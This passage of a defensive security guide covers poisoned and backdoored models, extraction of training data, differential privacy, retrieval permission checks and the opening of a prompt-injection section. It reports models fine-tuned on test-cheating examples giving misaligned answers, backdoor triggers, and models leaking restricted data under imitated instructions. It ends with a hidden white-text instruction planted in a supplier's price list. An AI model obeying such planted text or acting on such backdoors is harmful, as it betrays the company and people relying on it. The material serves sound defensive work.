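Model signing has the same limits as data signing. A model's signature is still valid if the developer trained the model on poisoned data. The joint guidance warns that models built on a compromised model can inherit its faults, and advises caution with any model whose developer gives no assurances about the training data. In a hypothetical scenario, Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one poisoned medical model could affect 50 to 200 institutions. The manufacturer should also sign its own fine-tuned models, and record the hashes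 of the base model, the training set and the training code with each one.

Some model file formats allow an attacker's commands to run as soon as someone loads the file. Developers have often saved models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. An attacker can include commands in these instructions, and they run with the permissions of whoever loads the file. The safetensors format stores only the weights and their names, types and shapes, so reading it doesn't run any stored commands. If a model is available only as a pickle file, staff can convert it on an isolated computer with no access to company data. Conversion removes the commands but not any backdoor in the weights.

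### Tests before release

Good scores on standard benchmarks are weak evidence that a model has not been poisoned. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) found that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored almost as well on them as clean versions. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) therefore advises developers and health systems to test specifically for planted misinformation and to check answers against medical knowledge bases.

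The manufacturer can run the old and new versions of its classifier on the same signed set of test documents and have someone read every document that the old version flags but the new one passes. Abtahi and colleagues propose a similar comparison across versions and vendors, but nobody has validated it. Comparing versions will miss any poisoning that already affected the old one. Comparing models from different vendors helps only if the vendors did not train them on the same poisoned data.

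Staff should test the model trained on the final mixture of data, because testing each source separately can give false reassurance. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating in simple tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. When the model was trained on these examples alone, 6.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned if the prompt included the same instruction. The figure was 15.7 per cent when honest examples made up 80 per cent of the training set.

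The company can also search for triggers by inserting unusual strings from the training set, one at a time, into design records that the classifier flags correctly and checking whether the score drops sharply. The search may require the exact string, because the backdoored models that Souly and colleagues tested mostly behaved normally when the input contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger. In the cheating experiment, however, an instruction similar to the trigger still led to misaligned answers 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 5.0 per cent for the untrained model.

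If a backdoor entered through the manufacturer's own data, the training set contains the trigger, so staff can use that data to list strings to test. They cannot do this for a downloaded base model if its developer has not published the training data. A trigger search that finds nothing is then only weak evidence that the base model has no backdoor, so the company should limit which files the model can read and which tools it can use.

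## Keeping sensitive records from being recovered from a trained model

A model can leak its training data even when nobody has tampered with the model. The manufacturer fine-tuned its language model on service reports that contain customers' names, serial numbers and occasionally the password to a machine's control panel, and the model's answers may include any of these details.

### Why models memorise

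A language model can learn to predict most of a service report from patterns that reports share, without storing any one report. But a password follows no pattern, so the model can predict it only by memorising it.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found that fine-tuned models first learn what the records have in common and then fit the details of individual records. Developers usually stop training when predictions on held-out text stop improving. When training continued past that point, memorisation kept rising until the model had made about ten times as many passes through the data. Small training sets and high learning rates (large weight changes at each step) also increased memorisation.

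Early stopping, which ends training once predictions on held-out data stop improving, protects rare details least. In one experiment, the answer in 20 of 2,000 training examples was a random number that the model could only memorise. When the researchers trained a model on such examples alone, training stopped after one pass. When they trained on the full mixture, the ordinary examples kept the held-out score improving for several more passes, and the model memorised the random numbers far more strongly. A set of service reports in which only a few contain passwords is a similar mixture.

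Models usually memorise text more when it is repeated in the training data. According to earlier research summarised in *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, memorisation rises by about the same amount each time the number of copies doubles. But Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that the number of times a name occurred in hospital records explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often they could recover it. Some of the most frequent names were in document headers, and the model memorised those only at a learning rate ten times higher. Counting repetitions is therefore a poor way to judge which customers' details are at risk.

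Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that larger models memorised more when training ran too long, but that model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the best point.

### Extraction, membership inference and model inversion

| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Access to the model's answers, and sometimes the beginning of a document | Text from the training data, such as a password |
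| Membership inference | A particular record, or much of it, and the model's confidence on it | Whether that record was in the training data |
| Model inversion | The model's scores or weights, and sometimes part of a record | The likely content of a missing field, or what a typical training record looks like |

Membership inference can reveal a diagnosis to an attacker who already has most of a person's record, because some training sets include only people with a certain illness. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that predicts whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Anyone who learns that a person's blood test was in its training data learns that the person has cancer.

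Model inversion can reveal a secret without recovering any record. If the manufacturer guarded its data with a word-count classifier trained on the director's memos, the model file would list words with their weights. Someone who found "Heron" there with a large positive weight would learn that the name belongs to something confidential.

Serious research on extracting training data from language models began around 2021. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of medical uses, reports that early experiments found rare, unique passages especially vulnerable. Newer research measures how often such leaks occur.

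### How much models leak

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books. They gave each model 50 word pieces from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 pieces, so a model that gives each correct piece a 90 per cent chance would produce the passage only 0.5 per cent of the time. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

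Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. An average over all 200 books would have hidden this. Famous books probably appear in many copies and quotations online, so the result is more relevant to a password repeated in hundreds of service reports than to one that occurs once.

A common measure of membership inference attacks is the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights to find out how strong such attacks can be. The AUC stayed below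 0.7 when a model saw each document once and the amount of training data grew with model size. It was highest for the model with 85 million weights, at 0.699, and was 0.553 for the largest model.

Those conditions resemble the first stage of training, but companies often fine-tune with several passes over a small dataset. When Hayes and colleagues halved the data for one model and trained on it twice, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. They also found no correlation between how easily an attacker could identify a document as training data and how easily an attacker could extract its text, so testing for one risk does not measure the other.

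Averages can also hide the people at greatest risk. For each of seven medical datasets, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random groups of patients to measure the attack's success on each patient separately. The overall AUC was close to that of random guessing, but the attack was almost perfect for a few patients. On skin images, no patients had an AUC of at least 0.95 with the smallest model, but one in ten did with a much larger one. In emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1 per cent as in the whole dataset.

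Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, a task that doesn't require patients' names. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model the text before a name, plus the name's first letter. Llama 3.2 1B completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards. The larger Llama 3.1 8B completed 83 before and 48 afterwards. The hospital's records are private, so the correct answers before fine-tuning were presumably guesses at common names. A count of names recovered from a fine-tuned model therefore means little without the same count for the original model.

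### Leaving data out and removing duplicates

The most reliable defence is to keep sensitive data out of the training set. Payroll files and contracts add nothing to a model that answers questions about repairs, and the company can delete the customer contact field from every report. It should choose the training folders by hand instead of relying on automatic labels, because a classifier with 87 per cent recall would let in 13 of every 100 sensitive files.

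The next step is deduplication, the removal of repeated text. In a 2022 experiment that *Merlin* describes, removing repeated passages from web data cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. To protect privacy, deduplication has to catch near-copies too. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a membership AUC of 0.59 for a passage that occurred once in the training data and 0.90 for one that occurred ten times. The AUC was still 0.87 when the researchers changed four word pieces in the copies, enough to get past common deduplication programs, and 0.68 when they changed about a third of the passage.

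Technicians create near-copies when they reuse an old report and change the date. The company can find the near-copies with software that compares whole reports for similarity. This software won't find a password that appears in 200 otherwise different reports, so staff should also search for unusual strings that occur in several files.

### Masking identifiers

Masking replaces names, numbers and other identifiers with placeholders or invented values. The NSA recommends realistic substitutes. If the software misses a real name, it is then hard to pick out among the invented ones.

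Published detection rates vary widely, even for a single tool. de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report that the small downloadable model mentioned earlier found 98 per cent of the identifying text in a general benchmark and 79.5 per cent in a set of medical and legal questions. It found 58 per cent of identifiers that appeared without explanatory words, but only 21 per cent of the addresses among them. In an outside evaluation, Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured a recall of 82 per cent on the medical questions and 49 per cent on English financial documents. The filter did best on email addresses and phone numbers, which have a regular form, and worst on people's names.

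If the manufacturer's service reports mention customers' names and addresses 20,000 times, masking with 98 per cent recall would leave 400 of those mentions unmasked. At 82 per cent recall it would leave 3,600, and at 49 per cent, 10,200.

The company can reduce the misses by tuning the filter on its own reports. When de Bourcy and colleagues tuned it on a tenth of the training examples for the medical and legal questions, recall rose to 96 per cent and precision rose from 41 to 96 per cent. Part of the gain in precision came from the filter learning that benchmark's rule that only the questioner's own details count as private. De Bourcy and colleagues warn against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity.

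Masking every identifier does not remove secrets that are not identifiers. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, added 100 invented patients to 5,000 synthetic medical records. They gave each invented patient a made-up drug name as the secret and repeated these patients' records up to 64 times. Such planted secrets, called canaries, let researchers measure leakage without exposing anyone. Masking with Privacy Filter gave little more protection than no defence, because the filter does not look for drug names.

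Zhao and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite each record, replacing any rare detail with a plausible invention, protected the canaries much better than masking did, though it made the fine-tuned model slightly worse at predicting new records. The strongest protection came from GPT-5.5, a commercial model, so a company that wanted it would have to send its records to an outside provider. Rewriting is also poorly suited to some purposes, because a rare fault that could identify a customer may also be something a technician needs to know about.

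### Differential privacy

None of these steps limits what a model can learn from the details that remain. Differential privacy does, whichever details they are. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible resulting models,

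P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

When ε is small, training is about as likely to produce any given set of models with the record as without it. δ, which should be tiny, allows for rare outcomes in which the limit set by ε fails.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let *S* be all the models that would make an attacker say "this record was in the training set". If the record was in it, the left side is the attacker's true positive rate. If it was not, the probability on the right is the false positive rate. Therefore

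true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At ε = 2, e^ε is 7.39. Ignoring δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 7.4 per cent of members. The attacker's odds that a particular record was in the training data can grow at most 7.39 times, so a probability of 1 per cent can rise to only about 7 per cent. At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, and the formula no longer gives a useful limit at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

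The usual method, differentially private gradient descent, changes how each training step works:

1. The program draws a random batch of records.
2. For each record, it calculates the gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change each weight to reduce the error on that record.
3. It clips each gradient *g* to a maximum length *C* by multiplying it by min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖), where ‖*g*‖ is the gradient's length. With *C* = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
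4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every number and divides by the expected batch size.
5. It changes the weights according to this noisy average.
6. An accounting program works out how much of the privacy budget ε the steps so far have used, and training stops before the total exceeds the limit.

Clipping limits the influence of any one record, and the noise hides the influence that remains. A larger σ adds more noise, which uses less of the privacy budget at each step but makes the weight changes less accurate.

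### The cost in accuracy

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google used this method to train a language model with 1 billion weights from scratch. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 word pieces. The researchers tested about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some.

VaultGemma answered 52 per cent of simple science questions correctly, compared with 71 per cent for the ordinary Gemma 3 1B and 51 per cent for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On trivia questions, VaultGemma scored 11 per cent, Gemma 3 1B 40 per cent and GPT-2 6 per cent. A large gap on trivia is expected because the training procedure treats a fact that appears in few documents largely as it would a private detail. Some of the difference may have other causes, since Gemma 3 is a newer design and VaultGemma was trained on the data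 used for the older Gemma 2.

Google Research's announcement, *VaultGemma*, explains that private training is less stable and needs much larger batches and more computing power. VaultGemma's batches averaged 518,000 sequences, so each sequence's share of the noise was small. With a batch of 500 service reports and the same noise, each report's share would be about a thousand times larger. Google Research's list of privacy posts, *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention*, names no successor to VaultGemma between December 2025 and October 2026.

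A company can also apply differential privacy only when it fine-tunes. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives the scores of two small models on two tasks:

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, sorting news by topic | 90% | 77% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 80% | 48% | 46% |
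| VaultGemma 1B, sorting news by topic | 91% | 84% | 83% |
| VaultGemma 1B, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 60% | 38% | 36% |

VaultGemma with private fine-tuning did little better than guessing on the sentence task, which has three possible answers. Relaxing the privacy budget from 3 to 8 regained at most two points of accuracy. Based on these results, a company that accepts the loss of accuracy has little reason to choose the weaker guarantee.

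Other training methods cost less but guarantee nothing. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide the records into two halves and train a reference model on one. While they train the second model on the other half, they add a penalty for each word piece:

penalty = *w* × max(0, log *p* − log *p*_ref − *t*)

Here *p* and *p*_ref are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to the correct word piece, *t* is a tolerance and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. Both models can learn shared patterns, so the penalty applies mainly to details that only one half contains. In tests on student essays and clinical cases, the method brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of predictive quality. The researchers have not tested it against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

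### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee applies to one unit of data, and whoever trains the model chooses the unit. If the unit is a record and a password appears in *k* records, the limit for the password is *k* × ε, and δ grows as well. At ε = 2, a password in five records has an effective ε of 10, so an attacker's odds can grow by a factor of about 22,000. VaultGemma has this weakness because its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times and the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

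Knolle and colleagues saw this effect at ε = 1 per record, where the attack on some patients with several records succeeded more often than the guarantee for a single record allows. Applying the guarantee to each patient rather than each record would fix this, and the manufacturer could likewise treat all of a customer's reports as one unit, though this would further reduce accuracy. Actual leakage can be much lower than the theoretical limit. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, private training at ε = 8 protected even the canaries that occurred 64 times, although the formula gives no useful guarantee for that many repetitions.

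Private fine-tuning does not protect the data used to train the base model. It also does not hide facts that many records support. If hundreds of contracts give dealers the same discount, the model can learn the discount without depending on any one contract. The guarantee covers only the model, so a thief who copies the training files gets everything in them.

### Fine-tuning or retrieval for the manufacturer

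A technician who asks how a colleague repaired a certain pump needs a fact from one report. A fine-tuned model could answer only if it had memorised the report, which the defences are meant to prevent. With retrieval, the assistant can quote the report to anyone with permission to read it. If the manufacturer deletes a report, it disappears from the search results, whereas removing it from a trained model is much harder. The manufacturer should therefore use retrieval for its service reports instead of training the model on them.

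Fine-tuning makes more sense for what the reports have in common, such as their format and abbreviations. The company can do this with a selection of reports from which customer details have been removed. It should use the lowest learning rate that gives acceptable results and stop when predictions on held-out reports stop improving. Differential privacy would not be worthwhile here, because the dataset is small and few outsiders can query the model. A hospital that wants to publish a model trained on patients' records has a much stronger reason to use it.

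Before release, staff should test the model with canaries. They could plant 100 invented passwords in the training reports, some once and some in many copies, and compare how well the tuned model and the base model predict them. If the tuned model leaks none, the true leak rate for secrets of the same kind could still be as high as 3 per cent. With 400 identifiers left after masking, that could mean 12 leaks, so only staff who may read the cleaned reports should have access to the model. The company should withdraw the existing model, which it trained on the raw reports.

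## Controlling which documents AI services and assistants can read

Models can read service reports even when the reports are kept out of training data. An employee may paste a report into a public chatbot, which sends the text outside the company, and the provider's terms then determine what happens to it. The manufacturer's assistant copies passages from company files into a model's input whenever it answers a question, and it may show that text to a colleague who has no right to see it.

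### What outside services keep

How much data a provider keeps depends on the product and the account. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on data from its business products, and customers of some, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, decide how long it keeps their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for eligible customers whose own software sends requests to its models. Under this arrangement, OpenAI keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after processing, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI warns developers that some functions may still store data. Personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid, do not qualify, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

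Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would keep business customers' data for 30 days when they use its most capable models, because some attacks only become visible across several requests. OpenAI also looks for such patterns, but it is introducing a system that searches text under the customer's control and sends OpenAI only a warning with the type of misuse. Anthropic has since begun to offer storage in the customer's own cloud, and lets eligible customers use zero retention in the meantime. A company therefore has to check the terms for its exact model and account, and again when it changes models.

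A company's contracts cover only the AI tools it has bought. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September 2026 that consumer AI services may store what employees enter or use it to improve the service. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the agency advises companies to reduce unapproved use rather than try to eliminate it, because they cannot block every AI tool. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71 per cent of UK employees have used unapproved AI tools at work. Microsoft benefits from a high figure because it sells an alternative that employers can approve.

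Approved AI tools can expose sensitive data. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI* (Coker, 2026) describes a survey by the security company BlackFog in which 47 per cent of security leaders reported that an AI tool had exposed sensitive data at their organisation. Of these incidents, 77 per cent involved a company-approved tool. BlackFog, which sells software for controlling AI use, announced the results in *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools* (McCague, 2026). The figures are based on what respondents reported rather than a count of leaks, and the share for approved tools may be high simply because staff use those tools most. Almost all the organisations had a policy on AI use, but 35 per cent relied on a written rule about what staff must not enter into prompts, with no technical means of enforcing it.

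Politico reported on 27 January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, the documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads triggered internal security alerts.

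CISA told Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, that Gottumukkala had permission for "short-term and limited" use of ChatGPT, which CISA's parent department prohibits for most employees. The agency did not confirm the uploads. Senator Grassley (2026) then asked it whether the report was accurate and whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the documents. If the report is right, the alerts recorded the uploads but did not prevent them.

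### Checking prompts before a model reads them

Prompt-level DLP checks what an employee types before the model processes it. Microsoft offers a rule that stops Copilot from answering when a prompt contains a chosen type of data, such as a passport number. This is separate from the rule mentioned earlier, which stops Copilot from searching the web.

Both rules check only typed text. They can block a prompt if a payroll clerk types one Social Security number into it, but DLP does not scan the file if the clerk attaches a spreadsheet with 800 of them. Like other pattern searches, the rules would also miss a paragraph pasted from the merger memo, unless an administrator had added "Heron" as a custom type.

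In the comments under an event page that Emily_Perina (2026) posted, a Microsoft employee explains that a sensitivity label does not stop anyone from uploading a file to another company's chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. If the label encrypts the file, the chatbot cannot read the contents. Endpoint DLP, which runs on the employee's computer, can block the upload. It cannot stop an employee from retyping the text on a phone, which is a good reason to provide an approved tool that people want to use.

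### How retrieval finds a passage

When an employee asks the manufacturer's own assistant a question, the software has to find the right passages among a million documents. It prepares for this by building an index:

1. An indexing program splits each file into passages and stores them with the file's label and list of permitted readers.
2. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning.
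3. When someone asks a question, the search program converts the question into an embedding too and finds the passages with the most similar ones.
4. It copies those passages into the model's input, together with the question.
5. The model writes an answer.

A common measure of similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds the results, and the bottom is the product of the embeddings' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "Are we buying a competitor?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the memo about Project Heron has (0.6, 0.8) and a canteen menu has (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. The question's similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 to the memo and −0.48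 + 0.48 = 0 to the menu.

The search therefore finds the memo even if the words "buying" and "competitor" never appear in it. This makes careless permissions more dangerous. A salary list may sit unnoticed for years in a folder open to all staff because nobody knows its name, and then appear in the answer to an innocent question about pay.

Microsoft builds an index of this kind automatically for every Copilot customer. Administrators cannot switch it off, but they can exclude a whole SharePoint site (a shared online workspace) from the company-wide index, such as the one with the payroll files. The exclusion also removes the site from ordinary search, so payroll staff can't use that search to find their files.

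### Checking the asking user's rights

An indexing program has to read every file it indexes, so it usually runs under an account with broad access rights. If the search program used the same account, an apprentice who asked about salaries would get passages from the payroll files. The search program must use the access rights of the person asking and take that person's identity from the login, because anyone can type "I am the head of HR" into a chat.

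There are four points at which the system can check permissions:

| Point | What the check does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Keeps chosen folders out of the index | Hides the files from authorised readers too |
| Search | Returns only passages that the user may read | Uses a copy of the permissions, which may be out of date |
| Just before the model's input | Asks the source system whether the user may open the file now | Adds a delay to every question |
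| After the answer | Searches the answer for restricted text | Misses secrets that the model has put in other words |

Checking permissions during the search is the most important control because it applies each user's own permissions and keeps text they may not read away from the model. In a Microsoft design, the index stores which users and groups may read each document, and the search program uses this information to filter the results. The program should filter before it picks the best passages. If it picks ten first and the user may read only two of them, the model gets just those two, even though other passages the user may read could have filled the remaining eight places.

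Copied permissions can be out of date. Companies use connectors to bring data from other systems into Copilot's index. Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) explains that most connectors used to update permissions only during a full pass through the source, by default once a day. If an employee moved from HR to sales in the morning, Copilot could have kept quoting them HR records until the next pass. Microsoft made more frequent updates generally available in July 2026. For payroll and acquisition files, the manufacturer should also check permissions in the source system just before the text goes to the model.

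Permission checks do nothing about hostile instructions in a document that the user is allowed to read.

### Protecting the index like its sources

An index that stores the passages as plain text is a second copy of the company's files, so anyone who steals it can read the payroll records without access to the payroll folder.

Storing only the embeddings reduces the risk but does not remove it. An attacker who can run the same embedding program can test guesses. For example, the attacker could write "Project Heron is the purchase of" followed by the name of each competitor, and see which sentence's embedding is closest to a stolen one. Researchers have also trained models that can recover much of the wording of short passages from their embeddings.

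The index therefore needs encryption and access limits as strict as those of the most sensitive file in it. When the manufacturer deletes a file, it also has to delete the file's passages and embeddings, including those in backups. Any outside service that calculates embeddings for the company receives the full text of every document, so its contract matters as much as the one for the language model.

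### The Copilot fault of early 2026

A company may want to keep certain files away from an AI assistant even when the person using it has permission to open them. Microsoft 365 has a data loss prevention (DLP) rule for this. An administrator chooses a label, such as Confidential, and Copilot must then leave out the content of every email and document with that label.

In early 2026 the rule failed for emails in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Copilot Chat summarised messages there that were labelled Confidential. Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue". Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that other folders did not appear to be affected.

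Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office 365 IT Pros. Microsoft issued an advisory, CW1226324, on 3 February. A log of the alerts, seen by the technology news site The Stack, shows that Microsoft identified the error and began deploying a fix within three hours of first logging it. A week later, Microsoft dated the issue to 21 January. The Stack could not determine whether this was the day an update broke the rule or the day of the first report, so the fault may be older.

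The advisory described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages" and attracted little attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later. By 20 February, the fix had reached most but not all of the affected customers. TechInformed notes that the public incident records do not give the number of customers or emails involved, or say when the defect entered the software.

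Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The user had written the emails, and the permission checks had continued to work. Microsoft also acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected content.

The rule exists to stop Copilot from processing certain documents, even for people who are allowed to read them. The reply addresses a different fear, that Copilot had shown one employee another's mail. A director may be allowed to read the merger memo but forbidden to have an AI system process it, perhaps because the company promised this to the other side. Copilot's summary is also new text, which the director could paste into an unlabelled document. Encryption would probably not have helped, because the author of an encrypted email normally keeps full rights to it.

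All the labels in this case were correct, but labels give no protection when the program that should act on them fails. Microsoft's rule also has gaps by design. It does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025, so Copilot may summarise a Confidential email from 2024. The rule also used to apply only to files stored in Microsoft's cloud, but itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* describes an update that extended it to files on employees' computers.

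Even when the rule works, an excluded file can still appear among the sources listed under Copilot's answer. A title such as "Offer for Project Heron" would reveal a good deal by itself, so sensitive files need names that don't indicate their contents.

### Leaving access decisions to the model

Some developers write the access rules into the model's instructions and let the model decide what to disclose. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025), in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, tested how well this works. They created a fictitious company with 45,233 employees and asked seven models questions about details such as salary, age and marital status. Each prompt contained the relevant employee's record, five other employees' records and two rules: employees may see all their own data, and they may see someone else's only if they work in HR or supervise that person. The models had to answer legitimate requests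 with only the fact requested and all others with a fixed refusal.

The table gives the share of correct responses for five of the models. In the last column, users imitated the format of the system's own instructions to support a false claim.

| Model | Legitimate requests | Unauthorised requests | Imitated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 96% | 65% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 45% |
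| DeepSeek-R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 95% | 35% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 35% | 51% |

Llama 3.3 had the best score on legitimate requests because it answered almost everyone. Half the requests were legitimate and half were unauthorised, so refusing every request would have been right half the time. GPT-4o mini did worse, at 46 per cent, though some of its failures were badly formatted answers rather than leaks. Even Grok-2, the best model overall, disclosed the data in about a third of the unauthorised cases.

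These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones follow instructions better, so their leak rates are probably lower. But even a low rate is a poor defence against someone who keeps asking. If a model leaks a salary in 1 per cent of independent attempts, a colleague who asks 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting it. Access decisions also varied when the same request was repeated in more recent tests by Thornton and colleagues, which used a different task.

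A database filter could have enforced both of the benchmark's rules without error. Fazlija and colleagues argue that real documents are harder to filter, because one HR file may contain both a public job description and a confidential performance review. Filtering whole files would either hide the description or expose the review. They add that a model can piece together a secret from several harmless passages. Both problems are good reasons to train models to respect access rules, and the paper presents this training as an addition to ordinary access controls. The manufacturer can solve much of the first problem by storing the description and the review as separate files with separate permissions.

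### Where the model runs

The company also has to decide who else may see the text while the model processes it. Encryption protects a file in storage and as it crosses a network, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the text in memory before a model can use it. Even a provider that deletes the text afterwards could read it while it is decrypted.

Confidential computing closes most of this gap. The processor keeps the memory encrypted and decrypts the data only inside an isolated area that the machine's operator cannot read. Before the customer's software sends anything, it requests an attestation, a statement that the chip signs with a built-in key. The statement contains a hash of the program in the isolated area. If the hash matches a version the customer has approved, the customer's software releases the key that decrypts the data.

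This protection has known weaknesses. Researchers have extracted secrets from isolated areas by observing how long operations take or which parts of the memory a program uses. Others have attached devices to a machine's memory and recovered the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Chip makers generally do not promise to stop physical attacks, so the customer still has to trust the people who guard the data centre. An attestation shows which program is running but not whether it works correctly, so a program with a coding error like the one in Copilot could run inside an isolated area with a valid attestation.

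| Option | Who outside the company could read the text | What the company relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Model on its own computers | Nobody, unless they break in | Its own staff's ability to secure and update the computers |
| Cloud model on business terms | The provider, while it processes and keeps the text | The contract and the provider's security |
| Cloud model with zero retention | The provider, during processing | The provider's promise to delete the text |
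| Cloud model with confidential computing | Nobody, if the hardware resists attack | The chip maker, the data centre and the approved program |

For service reports, a cloud model on business terms is reasonable. The merger memo justifies more effort, so the manufacturer could keep it out of the shared index and give the directors a model that runs on the company's own computers. All four options still need permission checks, because none of them affects which colleagues can access a document through the assistant.

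### Testing with planted documents

After the fix had arrived, Office 365 IT Pros tested the Copilot rule by sending an email labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The fault had affected the author's own organisation, but the author did not notice until a reader's comment pointed to the problem. Running the same test every day could have revealed the fault earlier.

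The manufacturer can extend this to every label, folder and role. Suppose it tests three labels, three shared folders, the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and four roles: apprentice, engineer, payroll clerk and director. One document for each label in each shared folder makes nine. Each role also has its own mailbox, so the two mail folders need 24 messages. The procedure for these 33 markers is:

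1. Give each marker an invented project name and a secret that occurs nowhere else, such as "The Kestrel valve failed at 4,817 cycles".
2. Write down in advance what each role should get: the secret, only the title, or nothing.
3. Wait until the markers are in the index and the rules are active. Microsoft indexes new files on shared sites daily, and changes to a DLP rule can take four hours to reach Copilot.
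4. Log in as each role and ask about all 33 markers, which makes 132 questions. Ask by project name and also by topic, because the two may take different routes through the search.
5. Look for the secrets in the answers and for the titles in the lists of sources. If the system records which passages went into the model's input, search those records too.
6. Remove one role's access to a folder and repeat the question every few minutes, to measure how long the old permission continues to work.

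The test must include some markers that the role is allowed to read. If the assistant cannot find those either, its failure to reveal the forbidden ones does not show that the permission check works. A forbidden marker that appears in only one answer out of ten suggests that the model receives the text every time but usually withholds it. The company should treat this as a failure of the permission check, even if the other nine answers were correct.

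Staff can run the questions automatically every night and after each software update or policy change. They can use the same markers to test the controls on outside services by typing a secret into a public chatbot from a company computer and then trying to upload the file that contains it.

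## Limiting the harm from instructions hidden in documents

A permission check can confirm that a purchaser may read a supplier's price list, but not that the list is safe for the assistant to read. If the list contains a sentence worded as a command, the assistant may carry it out. This is prompt injection, which occurs when a model follows input text that its operator did not intend as an instruction. The person who wrote the text does not need to have an account at the company or use the assistant.

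### One stream of tokens

A language model receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The company's instructions, the employee's question and the passages from the search program all arrive in the same sequence. Developers put markers between these parts, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes a model more likely to follow the text after one marker than after another, but nothing in the software forces the model to do so.

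Suppose a supplier sends the manufacturer a price list containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, for AI assistants to end every answer with "Have a sunny day".

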